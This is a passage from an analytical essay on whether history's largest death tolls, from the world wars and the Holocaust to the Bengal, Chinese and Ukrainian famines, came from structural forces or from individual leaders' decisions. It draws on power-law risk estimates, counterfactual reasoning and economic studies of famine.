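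Clauset extrapolated only as far as a war with a billion battle deaths. According to Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, he estimated the waiting time for such a war by assuming that the long peace reflects no fundamental shift. On the fit above, a war of that size becomes more likely than not after about 1,300 years.

Vasco Grilo's *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* argues that estimates like Clare's are far too high. Grilo used yearly conflict deaths, including civilians, as a share of world population from 1400 to 2000. He fitted 111 types of curve to the deadliest tenth of those years and calculated the yearly chance of extinction each implied. Across the curves, the median was zero, but the 95th percentile was about 5% a year.

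The choice of curve matters more than the data here, and data often can't show which curve fits best. *One law to rule them all?* quotes researchers who tested a collection of supposed power laws. They could rule out a log-normal distribution, a rival curve whose tail eventually falls off faster, for only one data set.

One objection to Grilo's method is that the median ignores how bad the worst curves are. If nobody knows which curve is right, the overall risk is an average across them, weighted by plausibility. The simple average of his results is 0.59% a year. Grilo rightly replies that 5% a year is unrealistic, because at that rate humanity would have had practically no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000. Even at 0.59% a year, the chance of survival would have been only about 3%. But at 0.01% a year, close to Clare's estimate, it would have been 94%, so six centuries of survival are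 almost no evidence against a risk that low.

Grilo gives more weight to another calculation, in which he fitted power laws to smaller and smaller groups of the deadliest years. The risk is similar to Clare's when he includes nearly half of the years, but falls to about 9 in a trillion per year, over ten million times lower, when he includes only the 32 deadliest. He thinks the deadliest years are the best guide to extinction and that 32 of them are enough.

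That confidence seems misplaced. Grilo scaled up the incomplete early records using guesses by Peter Brecke, who compiled the data and called his own figures "not much better than a wild-assed guess". The correction multiplies recorded deaths for the 1630s by about twelve. This moves the deadliest years from the world wars to the first half of the seventeenth century, the time of the Thirty Years' War. The 32 years may therefore represent little more than one war, with a death toll that depends on a guess. Clauset points out that uncertainty is usually greatest among the largest events.

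Grilo also argues that the tail has to fall off because a war can't kill more than everyone. That is true, but in his data the steep fall begins at about 0.1% of humanity per year, a thousand times below that limit, so the limit can't explain it.

Grilo notes that weapons improved greatly between 1400 and 2000, yet the data still suggest a tiny risk. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that each new weapon makes extinction likely. But for most of that period, no war could have reached everyone. Cirillo and Taleb note that a war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not Australia, whereas people now have the connections and the technology to kill the whole world population. Nuclear weapons existed for only about the last 55 of Grilo's 601 years, which is shorter than the average gap of about 93 years between wars with at least 5 million deaths in Cirillo and Taleb's data.

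## How can a mass death be traced to structure or to particular people?

Nobody can rerun the world wars to find out what caused them. Fearon (1991) argues in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that researchers who can't run experiments have only two ways to test a claim about what caused an event. They can imagine that the supposed cause was absent and ask whether the event would still have happened (a counterfactual), or they can look for real cases that are similar except that the cause was missing.

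Fearon's reason is that estimating the effect of a cause statistically requires more cases than causes. A researcher with one war and one suspected cause has nothing to compare, and so has to add cases, real or imaginary.

Historians often distrust counterfactuals. A. J. P. Taylor wrote that a historian should never speculate about what did not happen. Fearon replies that anyone who claims to know what caused a single war implies that the war would have been less likely without that cause. It is better to state that counterfactual openly and defend it with known facts and general principles, such as that leaders tend to avoid wars they expect to be ruinous.

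The imagined change also mustn't bring other changes that would affect the outcome, a condition that the philosopher Nelson Goodman called cotenability. Fearon expects this condition to be easier to meet for a single decision than for something like nationalism. Records often show that leaders considered alternatives, but removing nationalism from Europe in 1914 would also change the rest of Europe.

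This probably makes counterfactuals better at finding causes in people's actions than in structure. Comparisons across many cases may make structural causes easier to find, because differences between individual leaders look like noise in a large sample. The difference in method may partly explain why Clauset, who studied 95 wars, leans towards structure, while historians of 1914 write mostly about decisions.

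Counterfactual reasoning can also count too many things as causes. Pascal suggested that if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, Mark Antony might not have fallen for her and history would have gone differently. By that reasoning, her nose was a cause of the First World War. Fearon considers counting something as a cause only if it made the event clearly more likely than the alternatives, which would rule out Cleopatra's nose but probably not the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. The political scientist Jack Levy notes that people often say the war would not have happened without the assassination.

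### Individuals, states and the international system

In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz sorted explanations of war into three levels: the individual, the state and the international system. For the outbreak of war in 1914, the individual level includes the choices of people like Kaiser Wilhelm II and the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov. The state level includes each country's domestic politics and war plans, and the system level includes the alliances and the lack of any authority above the great powers. Waltz later emphasized the system most, arguing that competition leads states to behave alike.

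For the Holocaust, the levels might be Hitler, the Nazi system of government, and the war between Germany and the Soviet Union. Sorting causes this way helps historians avoid leaving any out, but it doesn't show which level mattered most.

The levels also do not match the distinction between structural and agential causes. Germany's only plan for a war on two fronts, the Schlieffen Plan, required a rapid attack in the west before Russia was ready to fight. A few officers had devised it, but by July 1914 their decision had become part of the structure constraining politicians who had played no part in writing the plan.

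### The First World War

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia whatever happened (the "blank cheque"), and Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Russia, which saw itself as Serbia's protector, mobilised its army. Germany then declared war on Russia and France and invaded Belgium, and Britain joined the war on 4 August.

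By the 1930s most historians blamed the First World War on impersonal forces. In 1961 the German historian Fritz Fischer argued instead that the leaders in Berlin had planned and deliberately started it, though he did not blame Germany alone. Annika Mombauer, in *Guilt or Responsibility?* (2015), reports that few historians accepted his whole thesis, but that by the 1980s most agreed that Germany was more responsible than the other great powers.

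Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility for the First World War more widely. Clark refuses to look for a guilty party, is much more critical of Serbia, Russia and France than earlier historians were, and calls the crisis "the fruit of a shared political culture". He shows that people in every capital favoured war. Critics complain that he leaves out much of the evidence of German scheming. Some also object to his title, arguing that the leaders of 1914 knew what they were doing.

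Fischer's account traces the war to particular people, since it implies that different people in Berlin might have kept the peace. Clark's account is closer to structural, because if leaders everywhere shared the same habits of thought, replacing a few would have changed less. But Clark also gives great weight to the assassination and the decisions that followed, so his view is not purely structural.

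Explanations based on alliances and mobilisation are more fully structural. Alliances could turn a local war into a general one, and each army had reason to fear mobilising last. Fearon discusses Stephen Van Evera's version, which attributes the war to a "cult of the offensive", the widespread belief among European leaders that whoever struck first would have a huge advantage. Van Evera argues that if leaders had understood how strong defence was, they would have felt less pressure to mobilise, their armies might have stayed behind their own borders, and the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would probably have remained minor.

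Scott Sagan doubts that one can remove the cult of the offensive and keep everything else the same, an objection about cotenability. He argues that in a Europe without offensive plans, a country with a purely defensive army could not have credibly threatened to come to an ally's aid, and this might also have led to war.

Sean McMeekin, another historian of the war, instead compares 1914 with real crises that came before it. Conscription and the arms race were just as advanced during the Balkan crises of 1908–09 and 1912–13, and France and Russia had been allies since 1894, yet no general war followed. This is good evidence that these structures were not enough on their own to cause a general war, but much weaker evidence that they didn't matter, because even if they made every crisis dangerous, several might pass before one led to war. The structure had also changed somewhat by 1914, when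 German leaders feared that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat.

Mombauer says historians now broadly agree that the First World War was not inevitable and that alliances and arms races did not cause it. According to her, they attribute it to the choices of individuals and to the military and political cultures in which those individuals worked. If that is right, the war is a poor example for premise 1. However, Mombauer is a participant in the debate, and one reviewer counted her among "Fischer's granddaughters". According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, every consensus so far has been fragile and short-lived.

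Her own account also allows for some structural causes. The timetable of the Schlieffen Plan gave German politicians little time to negotiate, and almost every government came to feel it had only one option. If those governments were right, other people in the same offices would have done the same.

### The Holocaust

Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews. Intentionalist historians argue that Hitler consciously planned and ordered the killing. Klaus Hildebrand, for example, sees Hitler's racial beliefs as the basis of the genocide. Functionalists argue that persecution turned into extermination step by step in 1941 and 1942, with much of the pressure coming from officials below Hitler. Hans Mommsen called Hitler a weak dictator and described a process of "cumulative radicalisation". Some historians take positions in between. Saul Friedländer, for example, is an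 intentionalist but rejects the idea that Hitler had followed a master plan since writing *Mein Kampf*.

*Working Towards the Führer* (Kershaw 1993) compares Hitler's way of governing with Stalin's. Stalin chaired all the important committees and sent out a stream of letters and directives. Hitler wrote very little, and a former adjutant recalled that Hitler never left his room before two in the afternoon when he was at his mountain retreat. By early 1938 the cabinet had stopped meeting. That October Hans Lammers, the ministries' only link to Hitler, had to beg him for an appointment because he had not been able to give a detailed report since 4 September.

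Officials could advance their careers by invoking Hitler's name, so they had good reason to guess what he would want and propose it. Kershaw calls this "working towards the Führer". According to the London Review of Books' *Hopping in His Matchbox*, Nazi institutions competed to make up Hitler's mind for him, and he often adopted a subordinate's policy as his own "irrevocable decision". On this account, Hitler's beliefs set the direction and competition among officials made policy more extreme. Times Higher Education's *A last word on the Führer and Third Reich* credits Kershaw's later biography of Hitler with achieving the synthesis of structure and intention he had called for.

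It can be hard to tell who decided what, even in a single episode. The London Review of Books gives the Night of the Long Knives, the 1934 purge of the Nazi stormtroopers' leaders, as an example of a quick decision by Hitler. But Kershaw says Hitler agreed to it late and reluctantly, after Heinrich Himmler and Hermann Göring had pressed for it with the army's support.

The Holocaust has an unusually good counterfactual. In November 1939 Georg Elser, acting alone, nearly killed Hitler with a bomb in a Munich beer hall, and only a small change to events would have let him succeed. Kershaw's comparison of Hitler with Stalin suggests that Hitler's death would have mattered a great deal. Stalin's personality cult had been added to an existing party and ideology, and the Soviet system outlasted him, but the cult of Hitler was the basis of the Nazi movement.

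The competition for Hitler's approval was structural, and the officials who took part were probably replaceable. But it depended on Hitler, who probably wasn't replaceable. Nobody can be sure what Himmler or Göring would have done in his place, especially as Germany had already conquered Poland.

Lebow (2009) warns in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction* that people's deepest assumptions about how the world works often come from outcomes that could have been different. If Elser's bomb had killed Hitler and no genocide had followed, historians would have one fewer case to learn from and might never have known how close the genocide had come.

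Comparison is less helpful here. Fascist Italy was also a dictatorship and persecuted Jews from 1938, but it did not start its own extermination programme. It differed from Nazi Germany in its leader and political culture, and it was not fighting a comparable war of conquest in eastern Europe, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

### Do small groups of leaders start mass killings?

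In *Final Solutions*, the political scientist Benjamin Valentino looks for a pattern in twentieth-century mass killings, which he defines as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. His cases include killings by communist governments, ethnic genocides such as those in Armenia, Nazi Germany and Rwanda, and campaigns against guerrillas, as in Guatemala. He finds that a small group of powerful leaders usually instigates the killing, often without the active support of the wider society. They use it as a strategy to achieve their most important aims or to defeat threats to their power. He thinks ethnic hatred, undemocratic government and social dysfunction matter much less than people commonly assume.

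A study that looks only at mass killings can't easily show what set those cases apart. The historian Norman Naimark, who endorsed Valentino's book, notes that it also examines cases in which large-scale killing did not occur. This makes Valentino's conclusion stronger.

The conclusion is hard to reconcile with some other accounts. Rummel blamed unchecked power, and Harff emphasised ideology. One could also object that strategy explains how leaders chose to deal with a supposed threat but not why they saw one. The Jews of Europe had no means of overthrowing Hitler, but his beliefs led him to regard them as a threat. A functionalist might add that much of the initiative came from below. In Rwanda, many ordinary people took part in the killing, although a small group may still have directed it.

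Valentino's finding seems to support an agential view, but his explanation for it is partly structural. According to Stanton's review of *Final Solutions*, Valentino sees mass killing as a rational choice by elites who want to gain or keep power when they feel threatened. If so, other leaders facing the same threat might make the same choice. Valentino recommends disarming the leaders responsible and removing them from power. Removing them would prevent a mass killing only if their successors behaved differently.

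### Three rules for labelling the same event

A researcher needs a rule to sort catastrophes into structural and agential ones. The rule could label each event by its earliest important cause, by every necessary cause (anything without which the deaths would probably not have happened), or by the last decision that could have prevented the deaths. The table applies these rules to both cases.

| Rule | First World War | Holocaust |
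|---|---|---|
| First cause | Structural: rivalry and alliances among the great powers | Structural: antisemitism and German political culture |
| Necessary cause | Both: offensive war plans, and decisions in Vienna, Berlin and St Petersburg | Both: competition among officials, and Hitler |
| Last preventable decision | Agential: Britain's entry into the war | Agential: Hitler's decision not to stop the killing |

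Not every historian would accept these entries. For example, offensive war plans were a necessary cause of the First World War only if Van Evera is right.

The first-cause rule favours structure, because some general condition came before almost any decision. But the result depends on how far back the researcher looks. The political scientist John Vasquez suggests that if the First World War had an initial origin apart from long-term structural forces, it was the murder of the Serbian king and queen in 1903, after which relations between Serbia and Austria-Hungary deteriorated. Dragutin Dimitrijević, one of the chief conspirators, later helped to plan the assassination of Franz Ferdinand. A researcher who stopped at 1903 would label the war agential. An intentionalist who traced the Holocaust back to Hitler's beliefs and stopped there would also label it agential.

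The rule about the last preventable decision makes an event agential almost by definition, since someone has to make each decision. It can also single out the wrong people. The historian Margaret MacMillan writes that a general war was avoidable until 4 August, when Britain finally decided to join. But British neutrality would not have stopped the fighting that had already begun on the continent. Mombauer argues that Britain had no real choice by then. If so, a different cabinet would probably have decided the same way, and the war would count as agential under the rule because of a decision that had a structural cause.

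Whether the Holocaust can be traced to structure or to particular people depends on what one counts as the event. Hitler could probably have halted the whole programme. But the last person who could have stopped a given deportation may have been a local official, whom the regime could have replaced the next day.

The same list of wars and genocides could therefore be mostly structural under the first-cause rule and mostly agential under the last-decision rule, even if everyone agreed on the facts. The necessary-cause rule is closest to the counterfactual test, but it often labels the same event both structural and agential.

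### Why causal shares need not add up to 100%

When both structure and leaders contributed to a mass death, researchers can't always divide the deaths between them, with say 60% due to structure and 40% to leaders. If both causes were necessary, removing either would have prevented all the deaths, so each accounts for 100% of them and the shares add up to 200%. If either cause would have been enough alone, removing just one would have saved nobody, so each share is zero.

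Most real cases probably lie in between. As an invented example, suppose that the leaders and war plans of 1914 together made a general war certain. The chance of war would have been 20% with the same leaders but defensive plans, 30% with different leaders but the same plans, and 10% with both changed. Changing the plans would have lowered the risk by 80 percentage points, and changing the leaders would have lowered it by 70. These add up to 150 because much of the risk depended on both the leaders and the plans, and so is counted twice.

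Fearon says that showing one cause mattered more than another requires at least two counterfactuals, each with only one of the causes present. In this example, war is more likely with the plans alone (30%) than with the leaders alone (20%), so the plans mattered slightly more. This comparison ranks the two causes but doesn't divide the deaths between them.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, assigns each cause a share of the risk so that the shares add up. One calculates it by removing the causes in each possible order and averaging each cause's effect. Removing the war plans lowers the risk by 80 points if done first, but by only 20 if the leaders have already changed, so the plans' share is 50. Changing the leaders lowers the risk by 70 points if done first and by 10 if done second, so the leaders' share is 40. The shares add up to 90 points, the whole drop from 100% to 10%.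 But these averages are a poor guide to prevention, because someone in 1914 who could have changed only the war plans would have lowered the risk by 80 points, not 50.

The same problem arises when historians divide blame among people. Gerd Krumeich holds the German leadership mainly responsible for the escalation in 1914. Herfried Münkler argues that if Russia had not mobilised and declared war, there would only have been another Balkan war. If a different decision in either Berlin or St Petersburg would have prevented the general war, both decisions were necessary for it, and neither makes the other less important.

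Premise 1, that the largest death tolls had structural causes, can therefore be true without counting against agential causes. Every large war and genocide on the list may have required both structural causes and the decisions of particular people. To support its conclusion about AI, the argument needs the stronger claim that other people in the same positions would have done much the same. A list of catastrophes can't establish that, however we classify them, but statistical studies of what happens when leaders change can test it more directly.

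## Do famines come from lack of food or from failed institutions?

Eight of the seventeen events on Steinhardt's strict list are famines, so premise 1 depends on most of them having had structural causes. A famine caused only by a failed harvest would be a natural disaster and poor evidence about institutions. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that famines often have other causes. He pointed out that starvation means some people don't have enough food to eat, which can happen even when there is enough food for everyone.

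### Entitlements

Sen's theory starts with what a person owns, which for many poor people is little more than their ability to work. They can use it to grow food or sell it for wages, and in some countries the state adds a pension or unemployment benefit. A person's entitlement is all the food they can legally obtain in these ways. People starve when their entitlement falls below what they need, unless they receive charity.

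For a person who sells one thing and buys food with the money, the entitlement is:

food = (amount sold × its price) / price of food

Suppose a farm labourer works 30 days a month for 1 rupee a day, and rice costs half a rupee per kilogram. He can buy 60 kilograms a month, and his family needs 40. If the price of rice triples to 1.5 rupees while his wage stays the same, he can buy only 20 kilograms, and the family starves. If his employer also halves his working days, he can buy only 10.

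His neighbour is a sharecropper, who farms someone else's land and keeps part of the crop. Suppose the neighbour's share is also 60 kilograms a month. If a bad harvest cuts it by a fifth, he still has 48 kilograms, and the price of rice hardly matters to him. The two families are equally poor in normal times, but only the labourer's has to buy its food.

The price of rice could triple without any fall in the harvest. If soldiers and factory workers in a nearby city start earning more and buy more rice, they can push the price beyond the labourer's reach. No one has to break the law or wish him harm. Sen observed that in Bengal in 1943 people died in front of well-stocked food shops. They had no legal right to the food, and the state was guarding it for its owners.

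A shortage can also raise prices, so the theory doesn't rule out lack of food as a cause of famine. Sen's separate claim that Bengal had enough food in 1943 could be false even if the theory is right.

### Bengal, 1943

Bengal was a province of British India, covering what is now Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal. The official inquiry put the death toll at about 1.5 million, but Sen calculated that the inquiry's own method gives about 3 million. Many victims died of cholera, malaria or smallpox after the worst of the starvation had passed.

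The inquiry blamed a serious shortage of rice. Japan had conquered Burma in 1942 and cut off imports from there. A cyclone that October, followed by floods and a fungal disease, reduced the main winter crop to 83% of its average over the previous four years. But Sen added up the harvests and imports available for 1943 and found that the rice supply was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years. It was 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine.

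The price of rice in Calcutta, Bengal's capital, rose from 13–14 rupees per maund (about 37 kilograms) in December 1942 to 37 rupees the following August. The government gave priority to the city's war industries and helped to guarantee food for more than a million employees and their dependants. In March 1943 it began buying rice in the countryside at the market price, however high, and prices there rose sharply. Villagers without such guarantees walked to Calcutta to beg, and in October relief organisations disposed of 3,363 bodies in the city.

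Sen's figures for the harvest may be too high. Nobody carried out sample surveys of Bengal's rice fields until after the famine, so the official estimates rested on officials' judgement. Sample surveys of jute, another important crop, exceeded the official estimate by 2.6% in 1941 and by 52.6% in 1946. With errors that large, a difference of 13% between two years means little. Sen's comparison also counts new harvests and imports but not rice left over from the year before, and the regional food commissioner, Henry Braund, described those stocks as "precarious" at the end of 1942. Bowbrick (2020), in *Toxic famine research and how it suppresses its critics*, accuses Sen of systematically misrepresenting the evidence, but the doubts about the harvest don't depend on that charge.

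In *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda (2010) looked for evidence that rice was being hoarded in Bengal, as officials insisted at the time. If Bengal had enough rice, someone must have been holding it back. In June 1943 the provincial government searched the countryside with the help of 30,000 temporary workers and found stocks of about 300,000 tons, almost none of it surplus. In August, 2,850 officers visited 250,000 homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah over two days and found little. Only 43 of the 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering that July concerned rice. When a good new crop arrived at the end of the year, prices fell by less than one would expect if traders had also been releasing large hidden stocks.

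Ó Gráda also notes that even in a normal year Bengal grew only about a pound of rice per person per day, so a modest shortfall could be deadly. Sen's account of a protected city and an exposed countryside still fits the evidence on who went hungry, but this thin margin suggests that Bengal needed food from outside. If so, the institutions that failed were mainly those that could have supplied it.

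Using soil moisture data, Vimal Mishra and colleagues (2019) found that drought lay behind five of the six major Indian famines they examined between 1870 and 2016. The exception was the famine of 1943, which they blamed on British policy. However, the danger to the 1942 crop was excess water, and Ó Gráda found above-average rainfall across much of western Bengal that autumn. The absence of a drought therefore doesn't show that the harvest was adequate, so the study supports Sen less than it may seem to.

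Wartime policy made the shortage worse. The army feared a Japanese invasion, so officials removed rice from coastal districts and seized or destroyed boats that could carry ten or more people. The loss of the boats ruined many fishermen and made it harder to move food. Other provinces held on to their grain. The government in Delhi had planned for the rest of India to send Bengal 370,000 tons of rice in a year, but only 44,000 tons arrived in the first seven months.

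In July the viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, asked London for urgent food imports, and Leo Amery, the minister for India, took the request to Winston Churchill's war cabinet. The cabinet held that the problem was hoarding and supported an offer of up to 50,000 tons of Australian wheat and 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley. At a pound per person per day, the full amount would have fed about 900,000 people for a year, in a province of some 60 million. In September General Claude Auchinleck, the commander of the forces in India, argued that importing food was at least as important as importing munitions. The cabinet still refused to divert ships to carry grain before the next Indian harvest.

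The provinces' behaviour is a good example of a structural cause, since each governor had to answer for hunger in his own province and not in Bengal. The shipping decision is harder to classify. Any British government in 1943 would have been short of ships, but senior officials and a general had argued for sending more food, and a different cabinet might have listened.

### China, 1959–61

The Chinese famine killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, almost all of them in the countryside. It took place during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise China quickly and farm in large communes. Grain production per person fell by about 15% in 1959, and the state took a larger share of it than before. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, argue that this doesn't explain the deaths. They calculate that after the state had taken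 its share, the 1959 harvest left rural people with 2,329 calories each per day on average. They estimate that people needed 804 calories to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy growth. The estimate of 804 looks too low, but the rural average was also above 1,871.

If there was enough food on average, some places must have had far too little. Meng and colleagues compared mortality with food production in 19 provinces. Officials had exaggerated the harvest figures, so the researchers estimated each harvest from weather, soil, land area and population. During the famine, provinces that grew more food per person had higher mortality. In other years there was no clear relationship.

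Mortality records could also be false, so Meng and colleagues checked the pattern in 511 counties using the 1990 census. Famine kills infants and reduces births, so a later census counts fewer people born in those years. Counties well suited to growing grain had unusually few people born during the famine.

They attribute this to how the state collected grain. Planners set each region's quota in advance, using harvest figures that were often two or more years old, and took a larger share from productive regions. They couldn't easily lower the quota when a harvest failed. Meng and colleagues give an example in which two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of food. There is an 80% chance of a normal year, in which region A grows 250 tons and region B grows 170. In a bad year, both harvests are 20% smaller. The planners want all three places to have the same amount on average, so they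 set quotas that would divide an average harvest equally.

| | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harvest (tons) | 240 | 163 | 0 |
| Grain taken or supplied | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Food left in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year the country has 336 tons of grain and needs 300, but people starve in region A, the best farming region. Region A lost the most when the harvest fell (50 tons, compared with 34 in region B), and the quota was not adjusted for the loss.

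Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32–43% of the famine deaths. Inequality between regions mattered because their model would have predicted little or no famine if every province had missed its expected harvest by the same amount per person. They also tested whether more productive provinces had simply followed Great Leap policies more zealously, and found that, if anything, those provinces had been less zealous.

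The government used fixed quotas because they gave local officials less reason to lie about harvests. Officials under-reported harvests to keep grain for their villages or themselves, and over-reported them to win promotion. Any government that tried to control all the grain in a huge, poor country with few telephones would have faced the same problem, which makes the quota system a structural cause.

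But Mao made the system much less able to correct itself. A purge in 1957 had removed many of the statisticians who estimated harvests. Mao cut meetings of the Standing Committee, the handful of men who decided on quotas, from twice a week to six times a year. In July 1959 Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, raised the possibility of famine at a party meeting in Lushan. Mao treated the criticism as an attack and had him dismissed, and that autumn the state took more grain than ever. Meng and colleagues think that if the leaders had believed Peng, they could have taken less grain and reduced the number of deaths.

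In 1957 Mao warned party members not to repeat "Stalin's mistake" of taking too much grain, which he thought had turned Soviet peasants against their government. There is little sign that he wanted peasants to die. The famine struck the Communist Party's own rural supporters, including people in the leaders' home provinces. The government began to respond in the summer of 1960, and in 1961 it ended the famine by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside. It could presumably have done some of this a year earlier.

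Many of the deaths would probably not have happened without both the rigid quotas and Mao's refusal to accept bad news, so the estimate of 32–43% doesn't mean that he was responsible for the rest.

### Soviet Ukraine, 1932–33

About 7 million people died in the Soviet famine, between 2.6 and 3.9 million of them in Ukraine. Stalin's government had forced peasants onto collective farms and was taking their grain to feed cities and pay for industry. Historians disagree about why Ukraine suffered so much. Robert Conquest and Anne Applebaum see the famine as a deliberate attack on Ukraine. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft see no special hostility to Ukrainians and attribute the high death toll to bad weather in a region that the state relied on for grain.

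Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024), in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, tested these views with data from Soviet archives. By their figures, Ukraine's harvest fell from 23.2 million tons in 1930 to 9.1 million in 1932, of which the state took 4.2 million. This left rural people with about 0.5 kilograms each per day, less than the 0.78 they needed by official Soviet standards. If the state had taken grain only to feed Ukraine's own cities, everyone in Ukraine would have had 0.79 kilograms per day. Ordinary losses in storage and transport would have wiped out that margin, but the standard was for people doing physical work, and people can survive on less. The other Soviet republics grew enough to feed themselves without Ukrainian grain.

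Markevich and colleagues then compared 19 provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. Among provinces that had grown the same amount of grain per person, death rates were higher in those with more ethnic Ukrainians. Their estimates imply that a wholly Ukrainian province would have had 51 more deaths per 1,000 people than one with no Ukrainians. The pattern also held within Russia and Belarus, but not for other minorities. It had not appeared in the famine of 1892, under the tsars, so it is unlikely that something about Ukrainian farming or village life caused it.

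All else equal, the state also took a share of the harvest 18 percentage points higher from a wholly Ukrainian province than from one with no Ukrainians. Markevich and colleagues estimate that if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as others, famine deaths would have been 92% lower in Ukraine and 77% lower across the three republics. About half of this effect came from the extra grain the state took, and other policies, such as restrictions on movement, may explain the rest.

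These percentages are less certain than they look. Nobody recorded deaths by ethnicity, so Markevich and colleagues inferred them from each province's ethnic make-up. Their model also predicts only about 1.5 million famine deaths in Ukraine, well below the usual estimates.

The weather may not explain the poor harvest either. Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine* describes research by Natalya Naumenko, one of the three economists, who found that the weather did not predict the fall in Ukraine's harvest and that more people died in districts with more collective farms. The article concludes from this that collectivisation must have caused the fall. That is plausible, but crop disease or weather effects that the model missed could also have caused part of it.

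No one has found an order from Stalin to starve Ukraine. But in August 1932, after dozens of Ukrainian party committees had objected to the grain quotas, he wrote to his deputy Lazar Kaganovich that the government "could lose Ukraine". In December the leadership accused Ukrainian nationalists of sabotaging grain collection and told regional authorities to crush resistance. In January 1933, as deaths were rising towards their peak, Moscow closed Ukraine's borders to stop peasants from leaving in search of food. Its aid in 1932 had come to about 15 grams per person per day.

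Markevich and colleagues leave open when the leaders decided to let Ukrainians die. The Five-Year Plan of 1928 would already have left Ukrainian areas with less grain than other equally productive areas, but its harvest forecasts were so high that no one would have starved had they been met. The leaders may have planned only to punish Ukrainians and then chosen to keep taking grain when the harvest failed. Markevich and colleagues hold the regime culpable either way.

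Bad information is a weaker excuse for Stalin than for Mao. Stalin knew the harvest was poor and lowered the original quotas in 1932, which shows that the system could adjust. He then sent two of his closest deputies to collect what remained. But other Bolshevik leaders also distrusted Ukrainian peasants and wanted their grain for industry, so a successor might have pursued a milder version of the same policy.

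### Do democracies prevent famine?

Sen later argued that famines are unlikely in a functioning democracy, because a free press reports hunger early and voters can punish a government that ignores it. India has had no famine on the scale of 1943 since independence in 1947, although it remained very poor for decades. According to Ó Gráda, research by Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess supports this reasoning. They compared Indian states and found that those with higher newspaper circulation and more accountable governments gave more generous disaster relief. Comparing states within India gives better evidence than comparing countries, because democracies also tend to be richer and more peaceful. But the research concerns relief, and most of the crises it covers were far smaller than the Bengal famine.

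Bengal in 1943 had an elected provincial ministry and competing newspapers, but it was hardly a functioning democracy. Britain controlled the army and the ships, and censors hid the extent of the 1942 cyclone until the following January. The *Statesman*, Calcutta's leading English-language newspaper, spent months repeating the official claim that there was enough food. It turned against the government only in the summer of 1943, when its photographs of the starving made headlines around the world, too late for many of the victims. Ó Gráda suggests that war can weaken the protection a free press normally gives against famine.

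British voters could remove Churchill's government, but Bengalis had no vote in British elections. Ireland was in a similar position during the famine of the 1840s. It sent about a hundred members to the parliament in London, but few Irish people could vote and its members were heavily outnumbered. So Sen's claim seems to hold only if the people at risk of starving can vote out those who control the food. Even then, the protection is incomplete, since people died of hunger under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, although in much smaller numbers than in Bengal.

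With that condition, the claim is good evidence for a structural cause, because it means that different institutions would have saved lives under many leaders. Leaders also matter to some extent, because elections work partly by replacing them.

### Starvation as a weapon

Alex de Waal, who has studied famines in Africa since the 1980s, argues in *Mass Starvation* (2017) that modern famines are political acts. He prefers to use "starve" as a verb for something people do to others. In his view, the world now has enough food, transport and aid to stop almost any famine, so famines usually happen because someone blocked the food or decided not to help. Many of his cases are wars in which armies burned crops, looted markets and besieged towns.

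This doesn't make every famine deliberate. The legal scholar David Marcus (2003) distinguished four kinds of government: those that starve people on purpose, those that recklessly continue a policy after learning that it causes famine, those that are indifferent, and those that are incompetent. Mao's conduct after Lushan fits recklessness better than purpose. Stalin's fits at least recklessness, and perhaps purpose once he had closed the borders.

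The famines of the 2020s offer clearer cases of obstruction. In August 2025, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies, governments and aid groups that grades hunger, found famine in Gaza Governorate, the area around Gaza City, and called it entirely man-made. Israel had blocked all supplies from March to May of that year and restricted them afterwards. It rejected the finding and denied that it was starving civilians. In November 2024, judges at the International Criminal Court had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The judges found reasonable grounds, a much lower standard than a conviction requires, to believe that both were responsible for using starvation as a method of warfare. In December 2025, two months after a ceasefire had allowed more food in, the IPC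 found that no part of Gaza was still in famine.

Sudan's army and a paramilitary group called the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) have been at war since April 2023. The IPC found famine in the Zamzam displacement camp in August 2024 and in the cities of El Fasher and Kadugli, both of which had been under siege, in November 2025. Two months before the second finding, a UN fact-finding mission had concluded that the RSF was using starvation as a method of warfare. Sudan's institutions had also collapsed, and hunger was severe in many places not under siege. But the siege of El Fasher lasted about a year and a half, and the commanders enforcing it could have let food through at any time.

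These recent famines are all far too small for Steinhardt's wider catalogue. They show that people still use hunger as a weapon, but not that such people cause the largest famines.

### Which famines were structural?

Bengal best supports the view that institutions failed, because wartime priorities, provincial self-interest and colonial rule caused most of the harm and nobody seems to have wanted the deaths. The main reason to doubt this is that the war cabinet refused to send more ships. The sieges in Gaza and Sudan support the view that someone chose starvation, though the legal question of intent in Gaza is still open. China and Ukraine support both views. In each, state control over peasants' grain made mass death possible, and a ruler kept taking the grain after being warned. The evidence of choice is stronger for Ukraine, where policy singled out one group and the leadership stopped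 its members from leaving.

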